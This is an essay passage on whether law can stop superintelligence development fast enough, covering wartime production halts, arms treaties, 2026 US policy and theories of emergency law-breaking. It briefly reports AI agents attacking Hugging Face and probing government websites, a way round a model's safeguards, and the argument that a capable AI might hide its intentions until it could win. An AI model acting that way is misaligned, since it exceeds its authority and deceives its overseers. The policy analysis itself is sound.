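Hearings, votes and treaties take time. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone within a few years may accept the five tests in principle but still fear that any measure that passes them would be too weak or too late. The worry about weakness is easier to answer, because governments have done drastic things by law.

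### Cars, nerve gas and lockdowns

American factories built more than three million cars in 1941 and, by the usual count, 139 in 1943. Congress had given President Roosevelt the power to allocate any material that defence orders made scarce, and after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 his officials used it to halt car production. They banned sales of new cars on 1 January 1942, and the last civilian car left the assembly line on 10 February, nine weeks after the attack. Officials rationed the roughly half a million unsold cars to doctors, police officers and others who needed one. A black market in petrol and tyres developed, but car factories were too conspicuous to operate in secret.

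The Roosevelt administration's halt to civilian car production was easier than it sounds, because a few companies made nearly all the cars and the government paid them to make tanks and aircraft instead. The AI industry also depends on a few chip makers and some very large data centers, and a government could soften the industry's resistance by renting idle chips for other work. But the United States was already at war when the halt came. Through most of 1941, when the danger was still a forecast, the car companies resisted deep cuts because sales were booming.

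The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) required countries to destroy the chemical weapons they already owned. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague verified that all of it was destroyed. The treaty came into force in 1997 and allowed ten years, with a possible extension of five. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both after the extended deadline. The American delay was partly due to people living near the depots, who objected to nerve agent being burned there, and Congress made the army find other methods at two sites.

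The Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop states that hid weapons from inspectors. Syria joined in September 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it for gassing a suburb of Damascus, and the last of its declared chemicals left the country only nine months later. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have since concluded that Syria's air force used sarin again in 2017. In March 2018 a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stockpile less than six months earlier.

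Pandemic closures were the fastest of these measures. On 23 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people to stay at home, and three days later regulations under a 1984 public health act made this compulsory. Parliament did not vote on them until May. Daily deaths peaked in the second week of April and then fell, though researchers disagree about how much the law contributed to the fall, since many people had already begun to stay in. The best-known breaches were gatherings in and around Johnson's offices in Downing Street, for which the police eventually issued 126 fines, including one to him.

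Lawful measures can close a major industry in weeks and confine a whole population in days. However, the governments that took such measures were each responding to a danger that their citizens could already see. The fastest measures also applied only within national borders, while a ban on superintelligence would have to work in every country at once.

### How long treaties take

The Security Council can bind every state within months, as it did over weapons of mass destruction in 2004, but only if none of its permanent members objects. Treaties generally take longer:

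| Treaty | Formal work on a text began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |

After a treaty enters into force, it can still take years to bring in major countries or achieve its aims. China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The Montreal Protocol, the quickest of the three, at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, over about ten years. It also had unusual advantages, because few companies made the chemicals and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

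A computation limit in an AI treaty would weaken while diplomats negotiated it. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, it would drop about tenfold during the 25 months that the Montreal Protocol took. By the time it took effect, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations agreed on the first day would therefore permit systems that had needed 10<sup>25</sup> when talks began. Over the period that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took, the drop would be about 150-fold. Negotiators could allow for this by agreeing on a procedure for lowering the limit, as the MIRI draft does, or by freezing large training runs while they talked.

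### How much time is there?

Measures of AI progress differ, and so do views about what they mean. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the software tasks that these systems can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 200 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over 25 months, the slower rate would multiply it by about 15 and the faster one by nearly 400. METR has since warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the best systems have reached. Task length is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is.

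Forecasts vary at least as much. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feared in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). He was writing about a swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. A takeover of the internet would be serious, though well short of extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers put the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even very capable systems will change the world over decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly.

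If Amodei is right, a treaty that took as long as any of these three would come too late. But a treaty as slow as the CWC, started in 2026, would be in force by 2043, four years before the survey's median date. The same respondents' answers imply a one in ten chance that such a treaty would come far too late. Anyone worried about that chance has good reason to start negotiating now and to look for measures that could hold in the meantime.

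### What governments and companies were doing in late 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development. Sam Altman agreed, and said companies would need the American government's help with "international coordination". The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause like this can begin within hours, but the company decides when it ends, and its competitors don't have to join it.

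President Trump refused any slowdown. He wrote in reply to Amodei that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", AP reported. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, argued that a pause would "hand the frontier to China", according to Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026). Many opponents of a ban share that concern, and it is a fair objection to a pause by the United States alone, but not to one that also binds China.

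On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The name is misleading, because he and his officials use that phrase for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by that January date (CNA 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).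 This timetable is fast compared with any treaty, but a company that missed a deadline would break no law.

The United States and China had meanwhile agreed to a dialogue, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue's aims include sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi did speak of keeping AI "under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua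 (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

This falls far short of the MIRI draft, which would require the same two governments to inspect each other's data centres. They were still quarrelling over chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Advocates can take some comfort that the two leaders had met three times in a year and expected to meet again in December.

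Congress had passed no comprehensive law on advanced AI. In June a Republican and a Democrat released a 269-page draft bill that would have required reporting and independent checks, and overridden state safety laws for three years, according to Spencer Fane. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, saying this "can't wait until 2027".

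### Powers a president already has

An American president who changed his mind could act without waiting for Congress. On Friday 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to order Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models without a licence. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so that night it switched both models off for everybody. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the order threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons. Anthropic believed that officials were reacting to a way of getting round one model's safeguards. It replied that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

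The order was fast, but its legality is less clear. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a bill in Congress would grant the power over remote access that the order relied on. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Even if the courts uphold the order, it dealt with access to finished models and would not clearly let officials stop a training run inside the United States that no foreigner works on.

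Export controls on chips have a firmer legal basis. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced American chips to Brazil and four Asian countries, and the rule took effect three days later, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies with American headquarters are exempt. The rule was meant to keep the chips from Chinese firms, but a government could use the same power to slow AI everywhere.

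The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, goes further and purports to let the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, suggests that officials could in theory supply chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to prioritise different work. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act, because no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Another part of the act would protect companies from antitrust suits if they voluntarily agreed, with the president's approval, to pause their training runs or limit their growth. Altman and Amodei could sign such an agreement as soon as the president wanted one. Even so, LawAI concludes that full oversight of advanced AI would almost certainly need new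 legislation.

Officials are also tempted to use broad powers like these for other purposes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In November 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using it to make Nvidia take back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after he resigned. Pentagon leaders could have ordered the company to shift production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place (Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*).

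Officials also make requests that no statute requires anyone to obey. HSF Kramer (2026) describes reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release a model in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. By October, the administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system. It had not published the framework for this system, so outsiders could not tell which models were covered. Keeping the framework unpublished fails Fuller's requirement that authorities publish their rules.

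The United States therefore has more power to slow AI than it has been willing to use. It lacks a clear statute for stopping a training run and a president who wants to stop one.

### If the law falls short

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a new AI training run is under way in Nevada, and the president's scientists believe that nobody will be able to control the resulting system. No statute clearly lets the president stop the run and Congress is deadlocked, so either someone bends or breaks the law or everyone bears the risk.

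Yudkowsky would reject part of this choice. He argues that because the danger is worldwide, only law can remove it, and that unlawful force would add other harms without saving anyone. But he was writing about private violence. A president has troops and marshals who could close the building in Nevada, which would stop the run at least for a while, however the courts ruled later.

His argument still has some force against an illegal order by a president. A worldwide ban depends on other governments believing that the United States will keep to the agreement, and China has little reason to give up its own projects for a halt that an American judge could cancel next week. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he gave them back. An unlawful halt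 might gain a few weeks, but they would be useful only if Congress used them to pass a law.

### The policing that a ban would need

Some opponents of a ban think the dilemma is worse than this, because a ban strong enough to work would require policing that no free society should accept, even if a legislature voted for it. Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is the best-known statement of the problem. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if making them had required only glass, metal and a battery, because a few of the billions of people on Earth would have used them, and cities could not have survived.

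Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves its present condition. In that condition, states can't reliably solve global problems together or stop small groups from doing what almost everybody condemns, and people's motives vary widely. One remedy he considers is extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing an ironically named "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He warns that such a system could sustain a tyranny, but he thinks some devastating technologies, which he calls "black balls", would leave no better choice.

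Superintelligence would be like an easily built nuclear bomb only if people could build it on a laptop. Opponents are right that enforcing a ban could then be intolerable, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips.

If the extinction claim is correct, refusing a ban doesn't avoid the problem of intrusive policing. If anybody could build a deadly system on a laptop, people would probably demand surveillance necklaces anyway. The objection about policing is therefore strongest when an opponent also doubts that superintelligence would, by default, destroy the civilization that builds it.

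### Supreme emergency

Another answer is that the rules are good but give way in extreme cases. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer set it out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), borrowing the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill. Walzer believes that armies must not deliberately kill civilians, and that a political community may break this rule only if the danger is imminent, it is of an unusual and horrifying kind, and no other means will avert it.

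Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in 1940, Britain had few other ways to hurt Germany, and a Nazi victory would have been a disaster for civilised life everywhere. He thinks the bombing may have been justified then. By mid-1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, so Britain had other ways to win and the exception no longer applied. Most of the civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

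Extinction easily meets the condition about the kind of danger, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Walzer's leaders faced an enemy that had already conquered most of Europe, whereas the president's advisers in the Nevada case have a forecast that other experts reject. The exception also lapses as soon as a lawful alternative appears, and a government that has ignored lawful alternatives for years can hardly claim to have run out of them. Critics of Walzer add that leaders tend to see their own country's defeat as the end of civilisation. A claim that all of humanity is at stake would be even more tempting to abuse.

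However, Walzer was asking when leaders may kill innocent people. Closing a building in Nevada without proper authority kills nobody and would need much less justification. His argument is more relevant to an airstrike on a foreign laboratory with its engineers inside, for which he would probably demand much better evidence that the danger was imminent than anyone now has.

Walzer also thinks that a leader who rightly breaks the rule is still guilty of breaking it. Britain did not honour Arthur Harris, who ran the bombing, as it did other commanders, and Walzer saw some moral sense in this. The country had needed what Harris did but afterwards wanted to distance itself from it.

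### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross developed a similar thought into a theory of law. He wrote *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) in response to the measures governments took after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Lawyers usually assume that a government must handle an emergency within the constitution, by either following the ordinary rules or stretching them. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) challenge that assumption in *Models of extra-legality*. Gross fears that rules stretched in an emergency will stay stretched, because judges follow the precedents and everybody gets used to the new powers.

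Gross proposes extra-legal action, in which an official who must break the law to prevent a catastrophe says openly that he is breaking it. The law itself stays the same. The public then decides whether to approve what he did, through its legislature, a pardon or re-election, or to remove him, sue him or put him on trial. Gross argues that having to act before he knows the public's decision makes the official hesitate.

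In Nevada, the president would send marshals to stop the run and announce on television that no statute authorized the halt. Congress would receive the evidence and could ratify the halt or impeach her. Gross's theory suits this case fairly well, because the company can restart the run if the verdict goes against her. The theory is a poor fit for secret sabotage, since nobody can judge an act that the government denies. It also fails for an airstrike abroad, because American voters would judge the president for killing foreigners who had no part in the decision.

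The public would also have to judge the president without knowing whether she had prevented anything. And American presidents have less to fear than Gross assumed. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a former president has at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. Impeachment and elections remain, but neither would deter a president who is in her last term and has loyal senators.

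David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, rejects the whole approach. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that a government acting outside the law is using mere force, however good its motives, and that telling officials they may sometimes do so weakens the habit of obedience that restrains them. He wants legislatures, courts and officials to design procedures that keep emergencies under law, such as special tribunals that can examine secret evidence. He considers procedures that look legal but allow no real review, which he calls "grey holes", worse than an open gap in the law because they make arbitrary power look respectable.

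New Zealand's lockdown gives Dyzenhaus some support. In March 2020 officials told everyone to stay at home, but for the first nine days no valid order required it. A lawyer, Andrew Borrowdale, sued, and that August the High Court ruled that the instruction had been a necessary and proportionate response to the virus but unlawful, because it limited people's rights without a basis in law. Officials had already fixed the mistake with a proper order. The country got its lockdown in time, and nobody needed a theory that permitted the government to break the law. Gross could reply that the court did afterwards roughly what he wants the public to do. But the officials had never admitted a breach, and that admission is the part of his theory that matters most to him.

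Both men would have reason to object to the June export order. Lutnick did not admit to acting outside the law or explain how the law covered what he did. He applied export statutes to something they had never covered. If the courts accept this, a future official will be able to switch off a model for much worse reasons.

Dyzenhaus gives better advice than Gross for a danger that people have been discussing for years. Congress could pass a statute now that lets officials halt a training run at once and gives the company a prompt hearing, as the coal mine rule does. It could add the expiry dates and rising majorities that limit other emergency powers. With this power, officials would seldom need to break the law. If they had never asked Congress for it, lacking it would be a poor excuse for acting illegally. Gross's argument remains useful when no legislature foresaw the emergency or when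 a legislature refuses to act. The second case is more dangerous, because a president who overrides a refusal is overruling elected representatives who may simply have disagreed with her.

### Are the stakes overstated?

The dilemma disappears if the extinction claim is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should treat AI as they treated earlier powerful technologies, with product safety rules, liability and better defences against misuse. They warn that drastic restrictions on who may have AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile. On their view, slow lawmaking lets legislators learn from real harms before they act.

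The 2026 attack on Hugging Face did real damage without killing anyone, and it led companies to pause and governments to talk. If AI keeps producing warnings of that size well before it can cause a catastrophe, ordinary law may have time to adapt. Advocates of a ban answer that a capable system might hide its intentions until it could win, so the smaller warnings would stop before the largest danger arrived. Neither side can prove its view from the accidents so far.

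A government can safely rely on ordinary law only if it is also confident that the risk is tiny. While experts disagree so widely, a legislator who thinks the risk is most likely 1% still has a reason to prepare for a higher one. One way to prepare is to create a power to halt training runs, which imposes little burden while unused but does create a temptation to misuse it. The United States also has very little ordinary law for advanced AI to rely on. Europe has more, including powers to restrict a model that is already on the market.

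### Could private people use the same arguments?

A private saboteur might say that she too faces a supreme emergency, or promise to surrender to the police after smashing the machine. Walzer and Gross both make their arguments about public officials, but this focus may be no more than a bias in favour of states.

Walzer holds that an individual may attack her attacker but may not kill innocent people, even to save her own life. Communities in a supreme emergency seem to him to have larger rights, because they carry a way of life from one generation to the next and their leaders have a duty to preserve it. He admitted in *Just and Unjust Wars* that he was not sure he could fully explain the difference. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 2004 that if the survival of a community can justify terrible acts, it is hard to see why only states should be able to commit them, since a stateless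 people may be in greater danger. He thought it safer to give up the exception altogether than to extend it to rebels.

His criticism of the word "state" is right, because a resistance movement can represent a people whose government has collapsed or been conquered, as the Free French claimed to do in 1940. But the criticism doesn't help a lone attacker, who represents nobody. She may answer that no government represents humanity either, and that an American president has no more right than she has to act for the nurse in Lagos. That is a good reason to doubt the president's authority over Nigerians, but the attacker still has no authority over anyone, whereas the president has at least some over the company in Nevada.

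Gross needs officials for a more practical reason. His theory works only if the public knows who acted, can compare the act with the duties of the office, and can remove the person from it. A president also has intelligence and advisers, and there is only one president at a time. If every citizen could break the law first and ask for approval later, the public would face thousands of requests, many of them from people acting on opposite fears about AI. A saboteur who turns herself in shows the candour Gross asks for, and a jury may acquit her. But because she held no office with a duty to protect the public, the jury would be judging a defendant, as in Kaufmyn's case, rather than deciding whether to ratify an act of government.
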